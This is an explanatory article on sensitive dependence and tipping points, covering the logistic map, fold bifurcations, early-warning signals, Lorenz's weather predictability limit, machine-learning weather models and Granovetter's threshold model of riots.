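# Small perturbations, tipping points and the difficulty of predicting crashes

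## Sensitivity, tipping points and early-warning signals explained

The atmosphere, lakes, ocean currents, crowds and financial markets can all change abruptly after long quiet spells. Dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that covers such behaviour, describes how a system's state at one moment leads to its state at the next. A state is a list of the numbers needed to describe the system, such as the temperature and wind at each point of the atmosphere, the amount of algae in a lake or the price of a share.

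The theory explains sudden change in two quite different ways. In some systems, a tiny error in the measured starting state grows until the forecast is worthless, even though the system's rules and the conditions around it stay the same. Sudden change can also happen when a slow change in conditions, such as the amount of fertiliser that washes into a lake, removes the stable state the lake was in, and the lake moves to another. Anyone who wants a warning has to know which of these is at work, because growing errors limit how far ahead any method can make a detailed forecast, while a stable state that is about to vanish may leave signs in the data beforehand. Researchers have spent some twenty years looking for these signs.

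### How small errors grow

A system shows sensitive dependence when two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different later states. The logistic map, a one-line model of a population with limited room, is enough to produce it:

x(n+1) = 4 x(n) (1 − x(n))

Here x(n) is the population in year n, on a scale from 0 to 1. A small population nearly quadruples in a year, and a population close to 1 almost dies out from crowding. Nothing in the rule is random. If one copy of the population starts at 0.2 and another at 0.200001, they differ by one millionth of the full range. After 10 steps they are at 0.1478 and 0.1487, so either is still a very good forecast of the other. The gap first exceeds a tenth of the range at step 17. At step 20, one copy is at 0.82 and the other at 0.03.

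The gap grows by multiplication. Each step multiplies a small gap by the steepness of the rule at the current point, which is |4 − 8x|. Near x = 0.5 that factor is below 1 and the gap shrinks; near either end of the range it approaches 4. The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average of the factor's logarithm along the path, in other words the average rate at which a tiny difference between two states grows. For this map λ = ln 2, or about 0.69 per step, so a small gap typically doubles each time. After a time T an initial error has therefore become roughly

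error after T ≈ initial error × exp(λT)

Put the largest error that the user of the forecast can tolerate on the left, solve for T, and the result is the predictability horizon, the time after which the forecast is of no more use:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error)

With an initial error of 0.000001 and a tolerated error of 0.1, T comes to 16.6 steps, which fits the crossing at step seventeen. (Another pair of starting values could cross somewhat earlier or later, since λ is only an average.)

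Because the horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, large improvements in accuracy extend it only modestly. An instrument ten times as accurate adds ln(10)/λ to the horizon, here 3.3 steps, and the next tenfold improvement adds another 3.3. Doubling the horizon from 16.6 steps to 33 would require a starting value a hundred thousand times as accurate. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this sensitivity to starting values in a simplified weather model in the early 1960s.

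Some forecasts are still possible beyond the horizon. A rough measurement isn't enough to compute the value of x at step 100, but over a long run the logistic map spends about a fifth of its time above 0.9. A one-in-five chance that x is above 0.9 is therefore as good a forecast for step 100 as for step 1,000. This is a base rate, which is how often an event occurs in general, before one takes any warning into account.

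### How a stable state disappears

Suppose now that the state is known perfectly and the conditions change. The simplest model of the loss of a stable state is

dx/dt = μ − x²

where x is the state and μ is a condition that changes slowly. As long as μ is positive there are two values at which x stands still, √μ and −√μ. Push x a little above √μ and x² exceeds μ, so x falls back; push it a little below and x rises again. That state is stable. At −√μ the same test gives the opposite result. A small push upwards sends x all the way to √μ, and a small push downwards sends it off towards minus infinity. The unstable state thus marks the edge of the basin of attraction, the range of starting points from which the system returns to its stable state.

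As μ falls, the two states approach each other and meet at μ = 0. For negative μ neither exists, and x falls without limit. A bifurcation is a value of a slowly changing condition at which a stable state appears, vanishes or loses its stability, and this kind is called a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. The threshold is a tipping point, beyond which the system moves by itself to a different state, and this abrupt shift is called a critical transition.

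The equation μ − x² describes only the neighbourhood of the fold. A real system does not fall to minus infinity; it comes to rest somewhere else, and getting it back can be hard. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, use a standard model of vegetation under grazing in which both ends of the fall are visible. With their parameter values it reads

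dX/dt = X(1 − X/10) − cX²/(X² + 1)

where X is the biomass, the first term is its growth and the second is what the grazers eat, with c as the grazing rate. As c slowly rises, biomass declines gently to about 4.8. At c ≈ 2.604 that state vanishes and biomass drops to about 0.4. The drop comes from a positive feedback, a loop in which a change causes more change in the same direction: the loss per unit of biomass is cX/(X² + 1), and this grows as X falls from 4.8 towards 1, so thinner vegetation suffers heavier grazing.

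Bringing c back to 2.6 does not restore the vegetation, because the overgrazed state is stable there too. The vegetation recovers only when c falls to about 1.79, the equation's other fold, which is almost a third below the value at which it collapsed. This dependence of the state on history as well as present conditions is called hysteresis. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) points out that hysteresis can make an ecosystem shift effectively irreversible on any timescale that matters to managers, even after the original pressure has gone.

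The same small model also shows why a warning might be possible. Write the state as x = √μ + y, where y is a small deviation from the stable state. Then

dy/dt = μ − (√μ + y)² = −2√μ y − y²

For small y the last term is negligible, and the deviation shrinks as exp(−kt) with a recovery rate k = 2√μ. When μ = 1, k is 2, and a disturbance falls to 37 per cent of its size in half a unit of time. When μ = 0.01 the same recovery takes 5 units, and when μ = 0.0001 it takes 50. At the fold k is zero and there is no recovery. This slowing of recovery from small disturbances as a system nears certain bifurcations is called critical slowing down.

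The distance between the stable and the unstable state is also 2√μ, so in this model the recovery rate shrinks in exact proportion to the smallest downward push that would tip the system. One can therefore gauge the danger by measuring recovery from pushes far too weak to cause harm. In more realistic models the relation is less exact but often nearly linear, according to *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, the 2009 review by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues that set out the research programme.

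Scheffer and colleagues' central claim is that any continuous model near a fold shows this slowing, whatever its details. It ought therefore to appear before abrupt shifts in lakes, climates, brains and perhaps markets, including systems for which nobody has a trustworthy model. Laser and nerve-cell experiments had confirmed the slowing under controlled conditions, and an earlier analysis had found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the abrupt climate changes it examined. But Scheffer and colleagues acknowledged that it was still an open question whether complex natural systems would behave like the models. Experiments in whole lakes have since tested this.

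### From slow recovery to a warning signal

The most direct way to measure k is to disturb the system slightly and time how long it takes to return. This is practical for a tank of plankton but hardly practical for an ocean. However, natural systems receive small shocks all the time, and the pattern of their fluctuations depends on k.

Suppose that one random shock arrives in every interval of length Δt. Between shocks the deviation y decays at rate k, so after one interval a fraction φ = exp(−kΔt) of it is left, and then the next shock comes on top:

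y(n+1) = φ y(n) + shock

The number φ is also the lag-1 autocorrelation of the series, meaning the correlation between each value and the value just before it. For the variance, let s² be the variance of the shock per step. The shocks are independent of the current deviation, so the variance V of y must satisfy V = φ²V + s², which gives

V = s² / (1 − φ²)

Slower recovery pushes both quantities up, since old shocks have not died away when new ones arrive.

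| Recovery per step, kΔt | Lag-1 autocorrelation φ | Variance V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.16 s² |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.5 s² |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 50.5 s² |

Recovery is ten times slower in the middle row than in the top row, and the variance is almost five times larger, although the shocks are no stronger. In Scheffer and colleagues' example of a simulated harvested population, the correlation between successive states rises from 0.76 far from the threshold to 0.90 near it, and the standard deviation rises from 0.016 to 0.091.

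In theory, the variance becomes infinite as k falls to zero at the fold, but a real system tips before then. Its fluctuations widen while the edge of the basin moves closer, until an ordinary shock pushes it out of the basin. A rising indicator is therefore evidence of growing risk, but it doesn't show when the system will tip.

The two indicators also differ in what can distort them. If the shocks become stronger, s² and the variance rise, while φ does not change. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes consider this a current problem in ecology, because rainfall and temperature are becoming more variable and many monitoring programmes probably record that change as well. They add that a change of measuring instrument can bias both indicators. A rise in variance alone is therefore weak evidence of an approaching tipping point. A rise in both indicators is better evidence, but it could have other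 causes, such as shocks becoming more correlated from one step to the next.

### Computing a signal from data

An early-warning signal is a measurable change, such as rising variance, that theory predicts before a critical transition. Dakos and colleagues standardised the search for such signals and demonstrated their procedure on simulated data, where they could be sure there was a fold. They ran the grazing model for 1,000 steps with small random shocks while c rose steadily from 1 to 2.677. Biomass collapsed at about step 970, and they analysed only the data up to that point.

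The first step is detrending. Average biomass declines as grazing increases, and this drift inflates both the variance and the autocorrelation even without slow recovery. So they drew a smooth curve through the series, with each point a weighted average of its neighbours, and subtracted it to leave the fluctuations. They then computed the indicators in a rolling window of 485 points, half the series, moving it one step at a time until it reached the end. This yields a new series for each indicator, with one value per window position.

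They used Kendall's τ to measure whether an indicator is rising. It compares every pair of values in the new series and takes the share of pairs in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. A series that only rises scores 1, one that only falls scores −1, and one without a trend scores about 0. The autocorrelation scored 0.944.

A high τ means little by itself. Neighbouring windows share 484 of their 485 points, so an indicator drifts smoothly up or down for long stretches even when the system is not approaching a threshold, and a series of 970 points has room for only two windows that do not overlap. Dakos and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 surrogate series from a statistical model with the same correlations as the fluctuations but no approaching threshold, and counted how often chance alone gave an equally strong trend. The probability was at most 0.001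 for the autocorrelation, 0.073 for the standard deviation and 0.8 for skewness. Skewness measures lopsidedness, which should also change as the system shifts towards its other state. Only one of the three indicators passed the usual 5 per cent test, even with almost a thousand evenly spaced points from a system built to tip. The standard deviation did pass for most other choices of window and smoothing, which is somewhat reassuring but also shows how much the result can depend on those choices. When the smooth curve followed the data too closely, it removed most of the fluctuations, and the trend in the standard deviation could even turn negative.

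Measurement frequency also matters. If the interval between measurements is five times the recovery time, φ is exp(−5), or 0.007. If recovery becomes twice as slow, φ rises only to 0.08, which would be indistinguishable from zero in most real records. Many ecological records are too sparse or too short for the method.

An early-warning indicator can raise a false alarm, when no event follows, or miss an event that does occur. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) estimated the rates of both errors and found that common indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions, though an indicator based on a fitted model of the system did better. When events are rare, even a fairly accurate indicator produces mostly false alarms.

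Studies of past events can hide false alarms, because a researcher who picks only records that end in a collapse cannot find any. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe a subtler bias. A run of unusually large fluctuations may occur by chance and help push the system past its tipping point. Variance then rises just before the event even though the system's recovery from perturbations never slowed. The rate of false alarms can only be measured by including systems that did not tip.

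The indicators do not always rise before a transition. *Robustness of variance and autocorrelation* shows, with algebra and simulations, that variance may fall close to a transition, for example when an ecosystem becomes less sensitive near the threshold to the environmental factors that disturb it. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes discuss another case, critical speeding up, in which the basin in some ecological models becomes narrow and steep instead of flattening as it does in the fold. The pull back to the stable state then strengthens rather than weakens, so both variance and autocorrelation fall as the transition approaches. Someone looking only for upward trends would conclude that such a system was becoming safer. The indicators can also rise, though less markedly, before thresholds at which the system changes quickly but smoothly, without hysteresis.

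### Tipping without a bifurcation

The derivation of the early-warning signals assumed that conditions change slowly and shocks are small. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) sorts tipping into three kinds according to whether those assumptions hold, and demonstrates all three in one simple climate model. In the model, a planet's temperature depends on the sunlight it absorbs and the heat it radiates. A positive feedback amplifies temperature changes because a colder planet has more ice, which reflects more sunlight.

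In the experiment on bifurcation-induced tipping, sunlight fell by a small fixed amount each year until the warm state met the unstable state and vanished. This is the fold described earlier, and early-warning signals should appear before it.

For noise-induced tipping, they held all conditions constant and added random disturbances, and a run of these eventually pushed the temperature past the unstable state. The recovery rate never changes, so φ stays constant and the indicators have nothing to detect. The average time before such an escape grows exponentially with the ratio of the height of the barrier between the two states to the variance of the noise. This time can be very long, but a system that has gone a thousand years without tipping is no closer to it than one that has gone ten. Ashwin and colleagues accept an earlier conclusion that noise-induced tipping is intrinsically unpredictable.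 *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the difficulty mathematically. The signals are derived by dropping the y² term, which cannot be done for a disturbance large enough to reach the unstable state.

In rate-induced tipping, the stable state exists throughout but moves too fast for the system to follow. Ashwin and colleagues shifted a planet's reflectivity in a model from one harmless setting to another. The temperature left the stable state and later returned to it when the parameter governing the speed of the shift was 0.18 per year, but it never returned when the parameter was 0.19.

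A moving version of the fold shows what is going on. Let the whole landscape slide upwards at speed r, so that

dx/dt = μ − (x − a)², with a increasing at rate r

and write y = x − a for the position relative to the landscape. Then dy/dt = μ − r − y². The motion simply subtracts r from μ. The system can follow as long as r is less than μ; if r is greater, it falls behind for good, even though at every instant a perfectly stable state exists. A sudden jump in r from well below μ to above it would give no warning.

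Recovery can slow down before rate-induced tipping, although Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes conclude that it does not. In the sliding fold, the recovery rate is 2√(μ − r), so recovery slows in the familiar way if the motion speeds up gradually. Ashwin and colleagues allow for this in cases of steady drift that reduce to an ordinary bifurcation in a frame that moves with the state. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) also notes that rate-induced tipping could give early warning. When the drift is uneven, there may be no such reduction, and the signals are then not guaranteed to appear.

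Even a true fold does not fully satisfy the assumptions. Conditions have to change slowly compared with the system's recovery, but recovery becomes arbitrarily slow near the fold, so any steady pressure is eventually too fast. The effect was mild in the simulated vegetation, which collapsed about fourteen steps after the grazing rate passed the critical value at about step 956. Noise, by contrast, tends to tip the system before it reaches the fold, because the barrier in the fold model has a height of (4/3)μ^(3/2), which shrinks faster than the recovery rate. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues treat this combination of a slow approach to a bifurcation and a final push from noise as the common case in reality. The indicators can still help there, because the slow approach makes the push more likely to tip the system. They cannot help with a single shock large enough to tip a healthy system, such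 as a megafire in a forest.

The growth of small errors and the loss of a stable state can also occur together. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, consider systems that normally fluctuate chaotically, as the logistic map can, instead of staying at rest. Whether a given change tips such a system can depend on where the system is in its fluctuation when the change comes. In that case there is no sharp critical rate of change, and a forecaster could at most give a probability of tipping.

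## Weather and the limit that small errors set on forecasts

Edward Lorenz came across sensitive dependence by accident. Around 1960, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he was running a twelve-variable model of the atmosphere on an early office computer and wanted a closer look at one stretch of the simulated weather. He stopped the machine, typed in numbers from an earlier printout and restarted it. An hour later the computer had simulated about two months, and the new weather looked nothing like the old. The new values had matched the old ones at first, then differed in the last decimal place, then in the one before it, with the differences doubling about every four simulated days. Lorenz had suspected a weak vacuum tube, but a fault would have caused a sudden break, and these differences grew gradually. As Motter and Campbell (2013) recount in *Chaos at fifty*, the computer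 calculated with more digits than the three decimals it printed, so Lorenz had restarted it from rounded numbers.

The timing agrees with the horizon formula. Rounding a variable of about size one to three decimals introduces an error of at most 0.0005. After eleven doublings, which take 44 days at four days each, the error reaches about one. That falls in the second month, when Lorenz saw the last resemblance disappear.

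Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, showed that this was no quirk of one model. The core of the proof concerns systems that stay within bounds and keep coming back close to states they have been in before. Suppose such a system were stable, meaning that two states close enough together stay close for ever. After a near-return it would then follow its own earlier path, and its history would repeat almost exactly. A system whose history does not repeat must therefore be unstable, and apart from the daily and yearly cycles the weather does not seem to repeat. The paper's example is a layer of fluid heated from below, in three equations:

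dX/dt = 10(Y − X)

dY/dt = 28X − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X is the strength of the overturning motion, while Y and Z describe temperature differences within the fluid. Lorenz found that all the solutions were unstable and almost all of them never repeated.

Lack of repetition proves instability, as Lorenz (1982) later noted, but the theorem doesn't determine how far ahead a forecast can reach before its errors become large. The three equations don't impose a fixed limit either, since a more accurate starting state always lengthens the forecast.

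### A horizon that better measurements cannot move

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that the atmosphere is much harder to predict than the growth of errors in its large weather systems alone would suggest. A low-pressure system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, and the clouds contain eddies. Errors in the position and strength of the large system double about every three days, errors in single clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still. Small errors also spread to larger scales, since a misplaced eddy alters its cloud and enough misplaced clouds alter the whole system. Better observations confine the errors to smaller scales, but the smaller the scale, the faster the errors grow back.

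Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, puts numbers on the argument. Suppose a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes 10 km wide, and that with perfect observations its forecasts hold for 7 days. Now halve the width of the boxes. If errors at the newly resolved scale grow twice as fast, the halving adds 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

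| Box width | Horizon if each halving adds half as much as the one before | Horizon if each halving adds 3.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 7 days | 7 days |
| 5 km | 10.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 2.5 km | 12.25 days | 14 days |
| 1.25 km | 13.1 days | 17.5 days |
| about 10 m | 13.99 days | 42 days |

The right-hand column follows the simple horizon formula, in which each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by the same amount of time. In the middle column, ten halvings bring the forecast to within ten minutes of 14 days, and further halvings can never extend it beyond 14 days.

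Palmer's factor of one half is only an illustration. The real factor depends on how the atmosphere's kinetic energy is spread over large and small motions. In a scaling argument from seminar slides by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, ECMWF (2017), the time an error needs to spread from one scale to the scale twice as large is k^(−3/2) E^(−1/2), where E(k) is the energy at wavenumber k and a larger k means a smaller scale. If E falls off as k^(−p), halving the scale multiplies that time by 2^(−(3−p)/2). For p = 5/3, the value for three-dimensional turbulence, the factor is 0.63, and the times for successive halvings add up to 2.7 times the first one. For p = 3 the factor is 1, so every halving adds the same amount of time and the limit on forecasts disappears.

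According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to the 1969 model is that Lorenz emphasised results for a slope of p = 5/3 at the scale of whole weather systems, where theory and observation favour p = 3. The shallower slope holds in the atmosphere only below a few hundred kilometres, so the diminishing returns should set in only after forecasters have removed most of the error at larger scales. With the constants Lorenz chose, the model gave a forecast horizon of about an hour for single clouds, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

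In 1972 Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas. He was referring to a finite limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted, however small the initial errors. Many later writers have used "butterfly effect" for any sensitive dependence. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) restores the original meaning, which researchers who now test weather models for the effect also use.

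### Where the two weeks come from

The early estimates of the forecast limit came from simple models. *An Analytic Study of the Predictability* lists one week from Thompson in 1957 and two weeks from Charney and colleagues in 1966. In the model used by Charney's group, errors doubled every five days, so they grew sevenfold in two weeks.

Lorenz's 1982 paper, *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, used real forecasts from the European Centre. For each of 100 days, Lorenz compared the forecasts made for that day on different earlier days. Two forecasts for the same Friday, one made on Monday and one on Tuesday, differ only because they started from slightly different states. Lorenz used the growth of this difference to estimate how well a perfect model could do, and compared the forecasts with the weather that followed to measure how well the actual model did.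 He concluded that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time.

Forecasters have since made roughly that gain. They usually measure forecast skill with the anomaly correlation, which compares the forecast and observed departures from the seasonal norm across the map, typically for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (some 5.5 km up). They conventionally consider a forecast useful as long as this correlation stays above 0.6. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, put the useful range of the European Centre's forecasts at around 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier.

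To find out how much forecasts could still improve, they ran the Centre's 9 km model in groups of ten forecasts from six starting dates, three in winter and three in summer. The starting states differed by as much as today's measurement uncertainty in one set of runs and by a tenth as much in the other. Forecasts in the first set were as far apart as randomly chosen weather maps after 10 to 12 days, and those in the second after 14 to 15, so cutting the uncertainty tenfold added 3 to 5 days. Errors grew in much the same way in one pair of runs of an American model with a 3 km grid, which represents thunderstorms more directly.

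The growth of the errors fitted an equation that joins the two kinds of horizon:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error variance as a share of its maximum, a is the rate at which errors in large weather systems grow, and b is the error that small-scale processes such as thunderstorms keep feeding in. With b = 0, a small error grows exponentially and a smaller start always buys more time. With b above zero, even a forecast that starts with no error at all reaches an error of ε after a finite time:

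T = ln[(aε + b) / (b(1 − ε))] / (a + b)

Zhang and colleagues estimated, by extrapolating the fitted curve, that reducing initial errors below a tenth of today's, the smallest they tested, would extend forecasts by only hours or even minutes. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, have since tested errors down to a thousandth of today's with ICON, a physics-based model from Germany. As the errors shrank, the forecast horizon lengthened steadily until they were about a tenth of today's, then levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

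Two weeks is therefore a fair summary for single forecasts of large weather systems outside the tropics, though the exact figure depends on how much error one will tolerate. Smaller features became unpredictable sooner in Zhang and colleagues' runs, in under 3 days for those less than 200 km across and under 10 days for those less than 1,000 km across. All these limits come from models, because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with slightly different winds. If the models miss some source of error growth, the true limit is shorter. Zhang and colleagues lean toward a shorter limit, but they allow that processes not yet in the models could lengthen it.

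Current forecasts are still some way from the limit that small errors set. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that in ensemble simulations of two winter storms, the initial errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths. This suggests that large-scale errors often spoil a forecast before small-scale errors have had time to spread to larger scales.

### Machine-learning models without butterflies

Machine-learning weather models have reopened the question, because most of them contain no equations of motion and still forecast very well. Developers train a neural network on about forty years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network takes the state of the atmosphere and computes the state some hours later, often 6 or 24, and that output becomes the next input. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh,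 Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models now outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested the AI model Pangu-Weather by shrinking the initial differences between forecasts to a thousandth of today's uncertainty. In ICON, a physics-based model run with a 2.5 km grid, the energy of the differences grew about a hundred-thousandfold in twelve hours. In Pangu-Weather, the differences grew only at the slow rate typical of large errors. Taken at face value, this would mean that there is no fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted.

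Their 2026 study added five newer models, and none reproduced the effect consistently. GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, came closest, with fast early growth and an apparent limit of about 15 days. But its errors came from numerical noise, whereas errors in ICON start in areas of rain. The noise shrank to about a fifth when GraphCast ran on a different kind of processor, and in two other models it vanished. Selz and Craig attribute the failure to the training data. Each reanalysis state differs from the true weather about a thousand times as much as their test forecasts differed from one another, so the networks had no examples of what a tiny difference does.

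Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this kind of explanation in a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks of the same design on different portions of its data. The network trained on complete data at the finest time step reproduced the explosive error growth, but forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than the network trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals. In the latter network, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the toy atmosphere. These coarse data still include the average influence of the fast variables, but not the errors that come with them.

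The real models show a similar trade-off. The version of Pangu-Weather with a 24-hour time step is useful for 9.3 days and shows no butterfly effect, whereas the version with a one-hour step shows rapid growth of small errors and is useful for only 2.0 days. This evidence is weaker than the toy experiment. The one-hour version runs 24 times for each day of forecast, so its own mistakes have more chances to accumulate, and it generates more small-scale variation than the reanalysis contains. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the one-hour version shows the real butterfly effect. Still, the slow error growth in these networks seems to come from their smoothed training data, so it is poor evidence that errors in the atmosphere grow slowly.

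Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the view that small-scale errors limit forecasts to two weeks. They ran GraphCast from a reanalysis state, compared the forecast with the actual weather, computed how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, and adjusted the state to reduce it. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, and they cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In 61 cases they used higher numerical precision and adjusted the starting state to fit the weather over 32 days. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, and some skill was detectable until day 33. They reason that if small-scale errors capped predictability at two weeks, no starting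 state should lead to a good forecast that far ahead.

But the method needs the future weather as an input. The sensitivity that magnifies errors also lets a small, well-chosen change steer a model towards a known outcome, whereas Lorenz's argument is about forecasters who don't know the outcome. Two facts support Vonich and Hakim. The starting state contains less than 2 per cent as many numbers as the month of weather it has to reproduce, so adjusting it can't make the model match any arbitrary weather. The average adjustment also strengthens the tropical circulation, which other studies had found too weak in the reanalysis. However, applying only that average adjustment reduces errors by just 1 to 2 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement comes from adjustments specific to each day, and nobody knows how to find those in advance. Some of the improvement is also specific to GraphCast, since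 the adjusted states cut its error at day four by 62 per cent and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent.

Even without the butterfly effect, forecasters would have little hope of predicting the weather a month ahead. Small differences in GraphCast double about once a day, so extending the useful range from 10 days to 30 would require halving the initial error twenty times, which means making measurements a million times as accurate. Vonich and Hakim have shown that GraphCast can track real large-scale weather for about a month if it is given the right starting state. Their result doesn't establish how fast errors grow in the atmosphere, and Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on that question.

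The missing butterfly effect does not seem to make everyday forecasts worse so far. Measurement errors are still large enough to make it negligible by comparison, according to the Eos (2023) summary of the first Pangu-Weather test. Selz and Craig add that rare situations, such as heavy thunderstorms over North America, may be an exception.

### From one forecast to a probability

Predictability also varies from day to day, because small errors in the starting state change the later weather much more on some days than on others. To tell these days apart, forecasters run an ensemble, typically 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states that are all consistent with the observations. If 40 of the 50 show rain in a town on Thursday, the raw chance of rain is 80 per cent. Many models also add random variations to processes too small for the grid, such as cloud formation, because the large-scale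 state does not fully determine them. Further ahead, the forecasts spread out until the ensemble gives little more than the base rate for the season.

A probability is more useful than a single forecast to someone deciding whether to act. Palmer describes relief agencies that set a threshold in advance and send supplies when the forecast probability of an extreme event exceeds it. If acting costs 1 million dollars and prevents a loss of 5 million when the event occurs, it saves money on average whenever the probability is above 20 per cent. At exactly 20 per cent, the agency breaks even, although four in five warnings are false alarms.

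No single outcome can prove an 80 per cent forecast of rain wrong, so forecasters check many forecasts together. One test is reliability, which requires that about 80 per cent of the days given an 80 per cent forecast turn out wet. But a forecaster who gives the base rate, the long-run share of wet days, every day also passes this test. The Brier score also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), so lower is better. If 20 of 100 days are wet, forecasting 20 per cent every day scores 0.16. Suppose an ensemble instead gives 80 per cent on 20 of the days, 16 of them wet, and 5 per cent on the other 80, 4 of them wet. It is just as reliable but scores 0.07.

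Forecasters also compare the spread of the ensemble with the error of its average. If the errors are regularly larger than the spread, the ensemble is overconfident. Machine-learning ensembles may have this weakness. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) compares four of them with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. The four forecast skilfully but have difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth of spread at small scales. Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider it an open question whether this makes their probabilities less reliable several weeks ahead.

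### What daily checking makes possible

Forecasts have improved steadily over the long run. Besides the three days gained in general forecasts, Zhang and colleagues report that the US National Hurricane Center has gained almost a day of lead time per decade in predicting storm tracks. Its average five-day error for Atlantic storms in 2016 was smaller than its two-day error in 1990. Machine-learning models now match or beat the accuracy of general forecasts using little computing power, and leading centres are starting to use them operationally. Their known weakness, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues list among their failures, is extreme weather without precedent in the training data. Good average scores can hide this weakness because such events are too rare to move the average much.

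Forecasters could make this progress because they can check their forecasts against the actual weather every day. They issue a forecast whether or not anything dramatic is coming, so both false alarms and missed events are recorded. Before a centre adopts a new version of its model, it can test it on hundreds of past dates and see whether the errors shrink.

The number of trials matters most when checking probabilities. If a forecaster keeps giving a 10 per cent chance to events whose true chance is 20 per cent, the expected count after ten forecasts is two events instead of one, a difference that could easily be luck. After a thousand forecasts it is about 200 instead of 100, which is far too large a difference to be luck. A thousand forecasts take less than three years at one a day, but ten thousand years at one a decade. Researchers who forecast climate tipping have only a handful of past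 events to learn from.

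## Riots, revolutions and hit songs

Crowds can be as hard to predict as the weather, although their behavior need not be chaotic in the mathematical sense. People deciding whether to join a riot or a strike watch what others do, and each person who joins makes joining safer for the next. One person can determine whether this positive feedback starts.

### Two crowds that differ by one person

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter described each member of a crowd by a single number, a threshold, which is the share of the crowd that must already be rioting before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of zero will break a window alone, while someone with a threshold of 80 per cent waits until 80 per cent of the crowd is rioting and there is little risk of arrest.

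Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first window would still break, but nobody would join a single rioter, and the riot would end there.

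Newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, yet the average threshold is 49.50 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second. A survey of half the crowd would miss the decisive person half the time. Even a survey of everyone would work only if people knew whether they would join one rioter or hold out for two, and Granovetter doubts they can make such fine distinctions. Thresholds also depend on circumstances, such as how many police turn up, so they are hard to measure before people act.

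The example looks contrived, but smoother crowds can behave in the same way. Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is at most r. If a share r(t) is rioting now, the share in the next round is

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. Granovetter took crowds of 100 with an average threshold of 25, spread around that average in a bell curve, and varied only the width of the curve. The last column of the table gives the slope of F at the point where the riot settles.

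| Standard deviation of thresholds | Final number of rioters | Slope of F |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| 12.2 | 5.5 | 0.91 |
| 12.3 | about 100 | about 0 |

The jump just above 12.2 is a fold bifurcation, where the small stable riot vanishes. The slope is the fraction of a small disturbance that remains one round later, so it corresponds to the lag-1 autocorrelation φ, and it climbs towards 1 as the theory of critical slowing down predicts. But it would be of little use as a warning, because detecting critical slowing down means recording the fluctuations of one system as it drifts slowly towards the threshold, and a crowd disperses once it has acted.

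Whether a crowd riots also depends on who happens to turn up. Suppose that a large city has equal numbers of people with each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent, and that random crowds of 100 gather there. Granovetter calculated that 37 per cent of these crowds contain nobody willing to start, and another 14 per cent contain one starter but nobody who would follow a single rioter. More than half the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly. Two cities with identical populations can therefore have quite different histories of rioting by chance.

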